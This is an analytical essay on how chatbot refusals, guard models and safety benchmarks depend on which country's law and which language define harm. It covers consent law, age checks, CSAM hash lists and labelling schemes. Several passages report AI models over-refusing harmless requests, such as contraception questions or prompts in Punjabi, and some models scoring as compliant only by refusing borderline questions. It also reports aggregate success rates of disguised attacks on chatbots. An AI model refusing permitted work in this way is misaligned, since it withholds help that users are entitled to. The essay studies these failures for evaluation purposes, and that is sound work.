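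Using the local language did not make the models' answers more specific to each country. When Zahraei and colleagues asked in Arabic, the models gave identical answers for the 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. A chatbot that treats Arabic speakers as one population is unlikely to distinguish Tunisian law from Kuwaiti law.

Some of the variation in refusals between languages is easy to remove. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. A Llama model refused 25.0% of them in Amharic and 5.9% in Chinese, but none in either language after safety training in many languages. Other models still have large gaps. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a version of Mistral refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models often refused about half of harmless prompts, but English and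 six African languages differed more clearly in how often answers were off-target than in how often models refused. Equal refusal rates would not show that a chatbot follows local law, since it could apply the same foreign rule in every language.

### Which country a chatbot assumes

A user who asks a legal question often doesn't name a country, so the chatbot has to ask, answer in general terms or assume one. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (June 2026), Wang and Suresh tested what seven models do, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in both English and Mandarin Chinese. They ran each prompt with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful, and with one to give a single answer, which produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's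 rules each response relied on.

| Models and instruction | English prompt, US rules | English prompt, Chinese rules | Chinese prompt, US rules | Chinese prompt, Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, none | 29.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 42.9% |
| Chinese, none | 16.1% | 7.8% | 1.1% | 61.7% |
| American, single answer | 69.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| Chinese, single answer | 81.1% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 46.1% |

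Most of the remaining responses compared several countries or stayed general. The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's location, and all seven models showed the same pattern. When told to give one answer, they applied US rules to 74.5% of English prompts and Chinese rules to 53.3% of Chinese prompts.

The audit used phrases rather than real questions as prompts and focused on subjects such as taxes, labour protections and education, so its percentages can't be applied directly to sexual consent. Defaulting to American rules would still cause problems there. A 15-year-old in Vienna who asks in English whether a relationship is legal could get an answer based on American law, under which it would probably be a crime. That answer would also be imprecise, because each US state sets its own age of consent.

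No single default is safe for everyone who asks about consent. If a user's partner has gone silent during sex, an answer based on France's consent-based law is safer in any country, because under that law the user should stop. But if a victim asks whether the same event was a crime, that answer could lead someone in a country with a force-based law to expect a prosecution that won't happen. An answer based on a force-based law could discourage a victim in France from reporting it.

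Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the user's location or state which country an answer applies to. Follow-up questions are a nuisance, but one is usually worthwhile when the user asks about consent. If an answer cites a foreign statute, the user at least has a chance to notice the mistake, whereas a refusal doesn't indicate which country's rule it is based on.

### Refusals measured against China's rules

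China has a written standard for what chatbots may generate, so researchers can score models against it. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, September 2026) tested 20 models, 11 of them from outside China, on 2,303 questions in Chinese. An existing test suite supplied 2,100 of the questions, and the researchers wrote the other 203, which are about China's constitution. Three language models judged whether each answer complied with the rules and, separately, whether it was a refusal.

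Claude 4.5 complied in 98.3% of cases, slightly more than Alibaba's Qwen3 (98.0%). GPT-5.1 complied in 95.7%, Llama 3.1 in 76.0%, and Yi-34B, an older Chinese model, in 73.2%. Five of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold. On average, the Chinese models did better in all six categories. The gaps were widest on the constitution and "core socialist values" and narrower on commercial matters.

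A model can score high without being trained on Chinese law, because a refusal can count as compliance. Cui and colleagues attribute some models' high scores to refusing borderline questions, and a model that refused everything would probably score almost perfectly. A chatbot trained on cautious American refusal data can therefore do well under Chinese rules by accident, while over-blocking for users in countries that allow the answers it refuses.

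The results also can't isolate sexual content, because the Chinese standard groups obscenity with political offences under violations of core socialist values. Even with a written standard, three legal experts reached only moderate agreement on a sample of 249 questions (Fleiss' kappa of 0.61).

One way to spot a national rule in a chatbot's refusals is to check whether other chatbots refuse the same questions. *R1dacted* (2025) calls a refusal "local" if it reflects one developer's policies and most other models answer, and "global" if the other models refuse too. DeepSeek's refusals on Chinese politics are local in this sense. Refusals can also depend on the language of the question. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a finding that Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English, and *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high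 refusal rates for two Russian models when users asked in Russian about political figures.

This comparison works less well for sexual content. If most developers started from similar American taxonomies, an American rule would produce "global" refusals, and nobody comparing the models would recognise it as one country's rule.

### The minor in the text and the minor at the keyboard

An age limit in refusal data can apply to the people shown in the content or to the person using the chatbot. The two limits lead to different decisions about sexually explicit content.

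| | Content depicts only adults | Content depicts someone under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult user | Depends on the rules for adult content | Refuse |
| User under 18 | Refuse, where a law or policy protects young users | Refuse |

A 16-year-old's question about contraception isn't a request for explicit content, so it belongs in none of the four cells. A model that has learned only to react to minors and sex can miss that difference. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), researchers had Llama 3.1 answer a multiple-choice survey about abortion in the role of 627 women. In each run, the model refused to answer for 8% to 10% of the women, sometimes because the prompt "involves a minor". The survey didn't ask for a sexual depiction, and the users were researchers.

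The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars operators from giving minors "unsafe" chatbot features, including output that is, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

The law defines a minor as anyone under 18, but it also affects adults, because an operator may offer the restricted features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. A user's own claim to be an adult isn't enough, so anyone whose age is unknown must get the version for minors. The law applies to users who are physically in New York, whatever language they use, so it covers a French tourist there but not a New Yorker visiting Paris.

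The law takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from the part of the US child pornography statute that deals with computer-generated images. That definition will be awkward to apply to a text conversation, and the term "facilitate" is even vaguer. Legislators probably did not mean to stop a chatbot from explaining condoms to a 17-year-old, who is old enough to consent to sex in New York, but a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation gives operators a reason to refuse. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined.

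Operators that don't want to check everyone's documents can try age prediction, in which a classifier estimates a user's age from signals such as account details and behaviour. New York's rules determine whether a particular method is acceptable there. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users are minors, and the classifier identifies 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. The restricted version then goes to 900 minors and 450 adults, while 100 minors get the adult version. If the content filter in the restricted version catches 95% of explicit answers, the whole system stops about 86% of those that minors would otherwise see (0.90 × 0.95), because the age prediction and the filter both have to be right.

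Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states and opposes both universal age checks and content restrictions. Ambrose instead proposes a flag that parents set once on a child's device and that apps must respect. Adults would not have to prove their age, but the flag would not meet New York's standard, because a missing flag doesn't show that the user is an adult.

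### What developers fix worldwide

Large developers apply one age limit to people in sexual content, whatever the local law. OpenAI's policy, reproduced by ConductAtlas, bans sexualising anyone under 18, and Anthropic's defines a minor as anyone under 18, regardless of jurisdiction. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company also filters abuse material out of its training data and blocks attempts to produce sexual content involving minors.

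A worldwide age limit of 18 causes little over-blocking of realistic images because most national laws use the same age. For fiction, the limit is stricter than the law in many places, since 22 of the 61 countries in INHOPE's survey do not prohibit fictional text. A developer can reasonably accept this over-blocking, but should record such a refusal as company policy and not as a finding that the request was illegal.

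OpenAI also has a worldwide rule for young users. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17, which exclude first-person romantic or sexual role-play, even in fictional or educational settings, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*. The parents and experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) also thought explicit content was wrong for every minor. But many accepted light romantic role-play from about the age of 12, and several preferred to judge by maturity instead of a fixed age. OpenAI's rule is simpler to train and test, but stricter than many of those interviewed would choose.

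Developers can also specify what a chatbot should answer. An example policy in *REVEAL* (2025) forbids sexual fantasies "with or without consent" but requires the assistant to provide information on contraception, sexually transmitted diseases and sexual behaviour. Refusal data based on this policy would include harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones, which a model trained only on a list of prohibitions tends to refuse by mistake.

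OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organises the company's rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, and calls for models to use judgment where instructions don't settle a case. That should help when a user is writing a novel or asking a medical question, because the conversation usually reveals the purpose. It helps less with a question about the age of consent, because a model can't infer from a sentence in English whether the user is in Vienna or New York.

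## How test scores depend on the taxonomy behind the test

A test score measures how often a model agrees with the test's labels, so it depends on the rule the labellers followed. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, jurisdiction A forbids 400, B forbids 200 of those 400, and C forbids 100 of those 200. Suppose each law has a classifier that follows it perfectly. The table shows each classifier's precision and recall against each jurisdiction's labels.

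| Classifier | A's labels (precision / recall) | B's labels | C's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect by A's rule | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 25% / 100% |
| Perfect by B's rule | 100% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% |
| Perfect by C's rule | 100% / 25% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

The classifier that follows A's law has 100% recall and 25% precision on C's labels. The one that follows C's law has 100% precision and 25% recall on A's. Neither model changes between tests. F1 is 40% in both cases, so someone who sees only F1 can't tell which model over-blocks and which misses harm.

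A's test can even rank a poor classifier above one that is perfect for C. Suppose a classifier trained for A catches 70% of each type of item that A forbids and also flags 30 of the 600 items that nobody forbids. Its F1 on A's labels is 79, while the classifier that is perfect for C gets 40. On C's labels their scores are 34 and 100, so a company in C that relied on A's test would buy the wrong classifier.

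Averaging the three F1 scores doesn't solve this. B's classifier has the highest average, 78 against 69 for each of the others, but it still can't get below the error floor calculated earlier.

### Benchmarks built for particular countries

Most public safety tests apply one set of labels everywhere, but three recent benchmarks are designed around specific countries or cultures. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers ten countries. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) covers six places in Asia, using questions that combine text with a picture. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) also uses pictures and covers only South Korea. All three test chatbots, but they use language models to judge the chatbots' answers against a written taxonomy, which is much the same job a guard model does.

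| Benchmark | Places | Prompts | Sexual content | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL-SafetyBench | France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Türkiye, UAE, US | 5,500 | No category of its own; some sexual offences under "criminal activities" | Harms tied to local law and society in one part; local customs and laws in the other |
| Pluralis v0.1 | Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan | 6,448 | "Sexual content" and "sex-related crimes" | Fixed categories applied with local law in mind; customs scored separately |
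| KSAFE-MM | South Korea | 14,135 | "Sexual" | One taxonomy that mixes legality and propriety |

The larger part of XL-SafetyBench has 450 disguised harmful requests per country. Half of its 50 subcategories are the same in every country, including "deepfake pornography", and native speakers helped choose the other half for each country. The local ones include "illegal spy filming" in South Korea and "revenge-porn rings" in France. Sexual harm therefore mostly means offences against people, and there is no category for pornography, erotic fiction or sex education. Because a model should refuse every request in this part, the results can't show over-blocking.

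Across ten leading models from early 2026, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 34.5% for the United States to 57.0% for the UAE. The success rate varied far more between models than between countries, from 2.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary harmful requests, because Choi and colleagues kept only prompts that had already got past one of three other models.

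The smaller part has 100 everyday requests per country, each containing a detail that breaks a local norm, such as thanking someone with chrysanthemums in France, where they signify death. The model should notice the problem without being asked. None of the six categories concerns sex, but one, "legal landmines", covers laws separately from customs. Models noticed 56.3% of the legal problems and 31.5% of those involving symbolic taboos and gifts. Choi and colleagues suggest that models learn laws more easily because countries write them down. If so, a model might know a country's age limits better than its conventions on decency, but the study didn't test this.

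Models also didn't always apply the norms they knew. When Choi and colleagues asked short, direct questions about the same norms, the models recognised 83.2% of the problems, compared with 49.9% when the problem was one detail in a longer request. A quiz on ages of consent could similarly overstate how well a chatbot handles the subject in conversation.

Each question in Pluralis v0.1 is harmless until the user adds the picture. "Should I pack this?" becomes a legal question if the picture shows an e-cigarette and the user is travelling to Singapore, which bans them. Raters judge whether the answer is safe in the legal and social context of the place, and separately whether it is culturally appropriate. For example, encouraging someone to give a Chinese colleague a clock is safe but inappropriate, because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral.

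For sexual content, this separation is only partial. The sexual content category covers sexual acts, genitalia or fetishism "intended to arouse" and excludes clinical and artistic nudity. "Sex-related crimes" covers non-consensual acts, harassment, trafficking and CSAM. These definitions are the same in all six places and cite no country's statute. Erotic writing for adults could count as unsafe in a place where it is legal, because the definition is based on whether content is intended to arouse.

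Law also affects the cultural score. The most severe level on that scale includes breaking strict local laws. In one worked example, an answer that recommends keeping a pit bull in Taiwan fails on both scales. Breaching a country's obscenity law could also lower both scores, so a low cultural score may reflect a legal violation and not just impoliteness.

Parrish and colleagues call their results preliminary, with good reason. On chatbots with few violations, their automated judge missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people had found. If a judge missed 65% and raised no false alarms, a chatbot that broke a rule in 10% of its answers would appear to break it in 3.5%. The published scores are broken down only by place, language and cultural cause, so they can't be used to compare how models handle sexual content.

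**KSAFE-MM** has the most sexual material of the three benchmarks, with 1,877 prompts in that category. Kim and colleagues define this category as content that endorses or encourages "inappropriate and harmful intentions" in the sexual domain. Their examples are sexualised expressions, exploiting illegal visual material, justifying sexual crimes and objectifying people. The definition doesn't specify an age or a test of consent, and it groups crimes with remarks that are only offensive.

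On prompts built from Korean sources, the share of sexual prompts that produced a harmful answer ranged from 13.0% for the Korean model HyperCLOVA X THINK to 45.5% for the larger Gemma model. HyperCLOVA's lower rate partly reflects caution, since it refused 51.0% of all prompts in that set. Kim and colleagues describe one model that refused to translate public statements about a disputed island and explain the controversy, though it could have done both safely.

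On the other set, which adapts an English benchmark, GPT-5 nano gave harmful answers to 25.3% of the sexual prompts but to less than 1% of those about hate, violence or self-harm. The category score alone doesn't show whether the model's safeguards are weaker for sexual content or whether OpenAI trained it to allow some "sexualised expressions" that this taxonomy counts as harmful.

### The same answers, scored at 31% and 14%

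Kim and colleagues used two language models as judges and counted an answer as harmful if either judge did. On the prompts from Korean sources, the average failure rate across 12 chatbots was 30.9%. When they required both judges to agree, the rate fell to 13.8%, although the chatbots' answers and the written taxonomy stayed the same.

A union rule counts an answer if either judge flagged it, and an intersection rule counts it only if both did. Here the rules combine labels from judges instead of jurisdictions. Both judges flagged only 45% of the answers that at least one of them flagged (13.8/30.9), although neither was applying a foreign law. A tester who combined labels from several countries could create a similar gap between the union and intersection scores without changing the model.

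The ranking of the chatbots changed less than their scores. Rankings under the alternative rules had correlations of 0.69 to 0.99 with the ranking under the union rule, and the most and least vulnerable models stayed the same. This helps someone choose between models but doesn't establish how often the chosen model will fail. Rankings may be less stable when the rules come from different jurisdictions, because a model can be strict about drawings and lenient about written stories.

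### Language errors and definition errors

A classifier can score low in a country because it works poorly in the language, as Llama Guard does in Polish, or because it applies a different rule. Suppose two classifiers both have 100% precision and 25% recall on A's labels. One applies C's law perfectly, while the other applies A's law but works so poorly in A's language that it catches only a quarter of each type of forbidden item.

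| | Recall on all 400 items that A forbids | On the 100 that everyone forbids | On the 300 that only some forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows C's law | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads A's language badly | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The overall score is identical, but the items on which the laws agree tell the two classifiers apart.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives a good idea of how large errors due to language can be. The study tested five openly available systems on existing hate-speech tests in eleven languages. The tests contain the same kinds of case in every language, which limits the effect of differing definitions. The harmless cases resemble hate speech, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it. The hateful cases are implicit and contain no slurs or swear words.

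The table shows results for two guard models in five of the languages. The ranking score is the probability that a model scores a random hateful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The comparable figure for native speakers is their average accuracy on the two groups of cases.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | Better ranking score of the two | Native speakers |
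|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Even the best result, PolyGuard's 0.87 in English, is well below native speakers' scores. Five systems were tested in eleven languages, and 51 of the 55 combinations scored reliably below native speakers.

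Over-blocking varied little between languages, but missed harm varied greatly. Both models missed much or most of the hate written in Hindi, yet Hindi would look like the best-served language in a report that gave only the share of harmless cases flagged. PolyGuard made more errors of both kinds in Arabic than in English.

Larger models have not closed the gap. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard had an average ranking score of 0.81 over the other nine languages, up from 0.65 for a small version. The score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. Native speakers could separate the Arabic and Hindi cases well, so the cases were understandable. A different definition of hate is unlikely to explain scores this close to chance.

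In French, the models appear to outperform native speakers, but only because the annotators labelled as hateful 55% of the cases marked harmless in the test. They disagreed with the test's definition of hate, and more French training data wouldn't resolve that.

Sabadin and colleagues did not test sexual content, and the guard models are designed mainly to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. All three researchers also work for or advise a company that sells the kind of behaviour-based detection the paper recommends. But the systems and test cases are public, so others can repeat the measurements.

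A similar test for grooming would need pairs of messages that use the same words but differ in sender and purpose. For example, an unknown adult and an older brother planning a surprise might both ask a child to keep a secret. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset with such pairs in any language. Without such a dataset, nobody can say whether the gaps measured for hate speech are larger or smaller for grooming.

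Comparing languages within one country keeps the law constant. In Singapore, the weakest chatbot that Parrish and colleagues tested had a safety score of 0.24 in English, 0.19 in Malay and 0.64 in Tamil, where higher is worse. Differences in law can't explain the higher Tamil score, but poor grammar may explain part of it. Across the three chatbots, about 20% of the answers in Malay and Tamil were badly ungrammatical, compared with 0.7% in English.

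The opposite comparison would score the same texts, in one language, under two countries' laws. *Pluralis* has Tamil questions for both India and Singapore, but the two sets have almost no questions in common. *XL-SafetyBench* pairs each country with a single language, so Choi and colleagues can't separate the effect of country from the effect of language either. They plan to compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina. For sexual content, scoring the same texts under different laws would be the most useful of these designs, because any change in the correct labels would come from the law.

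Poor language skills can also make a model look safe. CroissantLLM, a small French model, gave unsafe answers to only 8.0% of the attacks in *XL-SafetyBench*, but 62.9% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent. It scored 21.6% on a general multiple-choice test in French, below the 25% or so expected from guessing. A model that produces nonsense will seldom explain how to commit a crime, but it also won't answer legitimate questions, such as one about contraception.

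A judge model's ratings can also depend on the language of its instructions. Kim and colleagues gave the same judge model instructions in English and in Korean. In one case, it rated an answer about manipulating photographs unsafe under the English instructions and safe under the Korean ones. They chose English because the Korean judgments tended to oversimplify the answers, but accepted that the judge would then miss some nuances of the Korean prompts.

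### A gap that every taxonomy shares

Comparing taxonomies can't reveal a problem they all share. Egal and Taskin's *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (November 2026) reports that 17 safety taxonomies, including those of Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation model and AILuminate, all lack a category for a child who reveals, without asking for help, that someone is hurting them.

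They examined the definitions of 174 categories and found that 104 describe the model's output and 25 describe the user's intent. Another 15 describe the user's own situation, mostly harm caused by the AI system itself, such as emotional dependence. The remaining 30 were too vague to classify. "Child abuse" appears repeatedly as something a chatbot must not describe or assist, but never as something that may be happening to the user.

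The child-safety benchmark KORA comes close to filling the gap with its category "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", but the category's definition covers what a chatbot must not say to a child. Egal and Taskin found that Arabic safety benchmarks also focus on the model's words, so adding more countries to the comparison wouldn't necessarily fill the gap.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 test messages are disclosures of this kind, and every taxonomy labels them "safe" because the child has asked for nothing harmful. A classifier that flags none of them scores perfectly on these messages under every taxonomy, while one that flags all 20 gets 20 false positives. Because the taxonomies agree on all 20 labels, the error floor for these messages is zero.

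Egal and Taskin tested how chatbots behave without such a category by writing five short conversations and trying them on six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 responses included the open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend after a partial disclosure. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child reported the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret, but they mostly missed the significance when a child mentioned their own situation in passing.

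This test was small, used invented conversations, and had only the two researchers as scorers. The audit is stronger evidence, although a short public definition may leave out instructions that a company gives its labellers. WildGuard and Safe-Child-LLM, two taxonomies in which every published category was too vague to classify, account for 26 of the 30 uncertain cases.

A new label alone wouldn't be enough, because existing classifiers normally respond to a flag by blocking or refusing, which would silence the child. Alerting a parent could be dangerous if the parent is the abuser. Children also often complain about their families, so a sensitive detector would produce many false alarms. Egal and Taskin therefore propose the category as something to measure, and leave open how a service should respond.

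### What a cross-country test should report

A tester should start by naming the statute or company policy behind the test, its version and its date, since laws change, as Hungary's did in October 2026. The report should also state how the tester combined several labels or judges, because that choice alone more than halved the failure rate in *KSAFE-MM*.

Each jurisdiction then needs its own scores for over-blocking and missed harm, measured at the threshold the service will use. A ranking score is also useful because it shows whether errors come from a badly chosen threshold or from a model that can't separate harmful content from acceptable content.

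**Contested items.** Testers should put the items on which jurisdictions disagree in a separate set. To identify them, testers need labellers from every jurisdiction to judge the same items, and they need to keep each verdict instead of a majority vote. At least two people should apply each rule, because vague wording can also cause disagreement, as Cisco's experiment with definitions showed. Errors on the agreed items then suggest problems of recognition or language, while errors that appear only on the contested items, and only for some jurisdictions, suggest a problem with the rule.

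Contested items may be rare in ordinary traffic. If they made up 3%, a tester would need a random sample of about 6,700 items to find 200 of them. Searching for contested items directly takes less work. The tester can then report those results separately and use the items' share of real traffic to estimate how many errors users will encounter. Adding the items to the main test without adjusting for that share would exaggerate the effect of legal differences.

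In practice, measured error rates always differ between the best and worst country, even if a classifier serves all of them equally well. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and 100 cases per language, chance alone produces an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst language. They recommend publishing the gap expected by chance next to the observed one. Reliably detecting a single language with an error rate ten points higher takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 800. Forbidden and allowed items each require that many cases, and the same calculation applies to countries.

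By this standard, some results by country are weaker than they look. In *XL-SafetyBench*, GPT-5.4 detected 85% of the cultural problems in the American scenarios and 52% in the Turkish ones, a gap of 33 points. If its true rate were 64% in all ten countries, 100 independent scenarios per country would produce a gap of about 15 points between the highest and lowest scores by chance. But the scenarios come in groups of five about the same norm. If the model always detected the problem in all five or in none, the expected gap would be about 33 points. The gap expected by chance is somewhere between these two figures, so part of the observed gap is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

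Readers also need to know who decided the labels. In *Pluralis*, Singapore's raters came from Malay and Tamil language groups, with none from the Chinese majority, and all the Hindi and Tamil raters in India were Hindu. South Korean raters agreed almost perfectly on English prompts (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9, where 1 is full agreement) and much less on Korean ones (about 0.5). But an outside company supplied the raters for the English prompts, while the project's own researchers rated the Korean ones, so the difference may come from the raters rather than the language.

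Who should label a test depends on whether it applies a law or a custom. Choi and colleagues required native speakers who had lived in the country for at least 15 years and had a degree, with law as one of several acceptable fields of expertise. Those requirements suit a test of customs, but long residence is a poor substitute for legal training when the rule is a statute. Lawyers or trained hotline analysts should therefore label tests of legal compliance. For tests of what people find offensive, developers should use residents from several communities and publish how far they disagreed.

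## Shared lists and labels that work across borders

The same child abuse images circulate in many countries, so police forces and hotlines need labels that colleagues abroad can use. They have tried two approaches. One is to list material that every country forbids. The other is to record what an image shows and then work out its legal status in each country.

### A minimum that every country forbids

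INTERPOL's Baseline is a list of hashes of known images and videos. According to INTERPOL's *Blocking and categorizing content*, three independent reviewers must confirm that a file shows a real child who appears developmentally prepubescent and that it contains serious sexual abuse. INTERPOL also uses the list to choose domains for a blocklist that it offers to internet providers.

Requiring three reviewers makes the list more precise but less complete. Suppose each reviewer accepts 90% of the files that meet the criteria and 5% of those that don't. If their mistakes are independent and all three must agree, the list will include 73% of the qualifying files and only about one in 8,000 of the others. Real reviewers probably find the same files difficult, so the gain in precision will be smaller. Precision matters because a company may remove a matching file without anyone looking at it again.

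According to INTERPOL, material that meets these criteria is illegal in all 196 of its member countries. The nonprofit International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children (ICMEC) reviews national laws, which provides a way to test this claim. It checks whether each country has a law specifically on CSAM, defines the material, criminalises offences committed with technology, bans knowing possession even without intent to distribute, and requires internet providers to report what they find. The latest edition, *Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023), rated the laws of 138 countries as sufficient, meaning that they met at least four of these five criteria. Another 10 countries had no legislation specifically on CSAM. The remaining 48 had some, but 34 of them did not define the material and 28 did not ban such possession.

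A country with no specific law may punish the same material under a general ban on obscenity, so these figures don't refute INTERPOL's claim. But "illegal" can't mean the same thing in every member country, since at least 38 countries had no specific ban on simple possession in 2023 (the 28 plus the 10). INTERPOL has acknowledged that some countries lack the legislation needed to support investigations. Treaties only partly fill the gap. *Online sexual exploitation of children* counts 178 parties to the main UN protocol on the subject but notes that international instruments do not automatically become domestic law.

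A company deciding whether to block a Baseline match can largely ignore these differences, because blocking will rarely be unfair to the uploader. The differences matter more if the company wants to tell the police that possessing the file was a crime.

The age criterion also varies with the source. INHOPE's *What is Baseline?* (2021) requires a child who appears to be under 13, and its *Annual Report 2024* repeats that wording. A child who looks 12 but has begun puberty would meet INHOPE's age criterion but not INTERPOL's. INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* counts ages 3 to 13 as prepubescent in its statistics. INTERPOL sets the standard, so its wording should prevail, but a developer who labelled training images by INHOPE's description would get a somewhat different set.

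The Baseline is designed to leave out older teenagers, material short of serious abuse, and drawings. INHOPE's wording excludes anything animated or rendered. INTERPOL's requirement of "a real child" doesn't settle how reviewers should treat an AI-altered photograph of a real child. Because the Baseline is an intersection rule, it causes almost no over-blocking, and nearly all its errors are failures to catch harmful material.

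The age criterion may exclude more than hotline figures suggest. Hotlines judged 91% of the victims in 2025 reports to be prepubescent, but that share depends partly on which cases analysts can confirm. IWF's *All-time hash data* describes images of 16- and 17-year-olds as widely distributed, but the IWF's analysts must be certain that a person is under 18 before they request removal.

A file that isn't on the list may still be illegal. Suppose a hotline holds 1,000 images that are illegal under its country's law, and 600 of them meet the Baseline criteria. A developer who labelled those 600 "unsafe" and everything else "safe" would teach a classifier to accept the other 400. Developers can use the Baseline for examples of unsafe images, but they need another source for safe ones.

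### Grading an image once

The IWF's IntelliGrade software links each image's hash to a description of the image instead of a single verdict. According to IWF's *IntelliGrade FAQs*, an assessor places the child in one of six age bands (0–2, 3–6, 7–10, 11–13, 14–15 or 16–17) and records the type of activity. Other fields record details such as whether the image is "self-generated".

The IWF then derives the legal status from the description. The activity label determines whether an image belongs in British Category A, B or C. For other countries, the IWF extracts the hashes whose labels fit the local definition. It offers sets compatible with the laws of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and with the Baseline. An analyst in Canada therefore doesn't have to view an image again to decide whether it belongs on a Canadian list.

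The method can be written as a formula. If *φ*(*x*) is the recorded description of image *x*, and *f*ⱼ is the legal rule of jurisdiction *j*, then

status of *x* in *j* = *f*ⱼ(*φ*(*x*)).

Adding a country means writing another *f* while keeping the existing descriptions. The result is reliable only if the country's law treats all images with the same description alike. Otherwise, the description is missing a fact that the law depends on.

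The age bands show how much this condition depends on the choice of labels. Legal limits of 14, 16 and 18 fall between two bands, so the bands are enough to apply them. A limit of 13 falls inside the 11–13 band, so to produce a Baseline set that follows INHOPE's wording, the IWF would have to record more than the band or leave out some images that qualify. INTERPOL's wording requires a judgement about puberty, which an age band doesn't record.

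By the end of 2025 the IWF's list had 3,224,085 hashes. Only 8,988 of them (0.3%) were of "prohibited" images, such as drawings, but a platform abroad may need to separate these from the rest.

One grading isn't always enough. The IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025, of which 317,101 were new to its list. The other 38% went through quality checks or had their descriptions corrected and extended. Descriptions can also only record what the software has fields for. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *IWF’s new tech capability accounts for thousands of additional child victims* (2024) reports that one new feature added 60,604 children to the records.

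### One item under three laws

Suppose an assessor records these features for an item:

- Photograph of a real person
- Apparent age 14–15
- Puberty begun
- Sexual activity, type 2
- No independent evidence of age

"Type 2" covers any activity that British guidelines place in Category B and that American companies code as a sex act. The American code comes from the Tech Coalition, an industry group. In that code, "A" means that the child does not appear to have reached puberty, and "B" means that the minor appears to have reached it. "1" means a sex act, and "2" means other material that meets the federal definition of child pornography. Mapping to German categories requires a choice between child pornography and youth pornography, which the hotline run by eco, a German internet industry association, counts separately.

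The table shows the result for the original item, followed by four versions that each change only what the first column states.

| Recorded features | UK | US industry code | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | Category B | B1 | Youth pornography |
| Apparent age 11–13 | Category B | B1 | Child pornography |
| Apparent age 11–13, puberty not begun | Category B | A1 | Child pornography |
| Drawing of a fictional person | Possibly a "prohibited image" | None, but obscenity law may apply | Depends on the act |
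| Apparent age 18 or over | None | None | None |

Changing the age band alters only the German category, and changing the puberty label then alters only the American code. The British category stays the same in both cases, so nobody could work out the German or American label from an archive that stored only "Category B". Storing only "B1" wouldn't be enough either, because it covers ages on both sides of the German limit and activities that British guidelines divide between Categories A and B.

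The American code also contains legal conclusions. An analyst who chooses "2" has decided that the image meets a definition in US federal law, so another country can't treat that label as a neutral description. A shared scheme needs labels for the facts behind that decision.

Applying some laws requires more than a description of the file. German law treats distributing such a drawing differently from possessing it, so the mapping also takes the user's act, *a*, as an input. Its formula becomes *f*ⱼ(*φ*(*x*), *a*).

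In the last version, the person looks like an adult, so the mapping assigns no child abuse category in any of the three countries. If police records establish that the person was 15, all three results change. The IWF relies on such information from the British police database to confirm the ages of older victims. Apparent age and verified age therefore need separate fields, with the verified age left blank when it is unknown.

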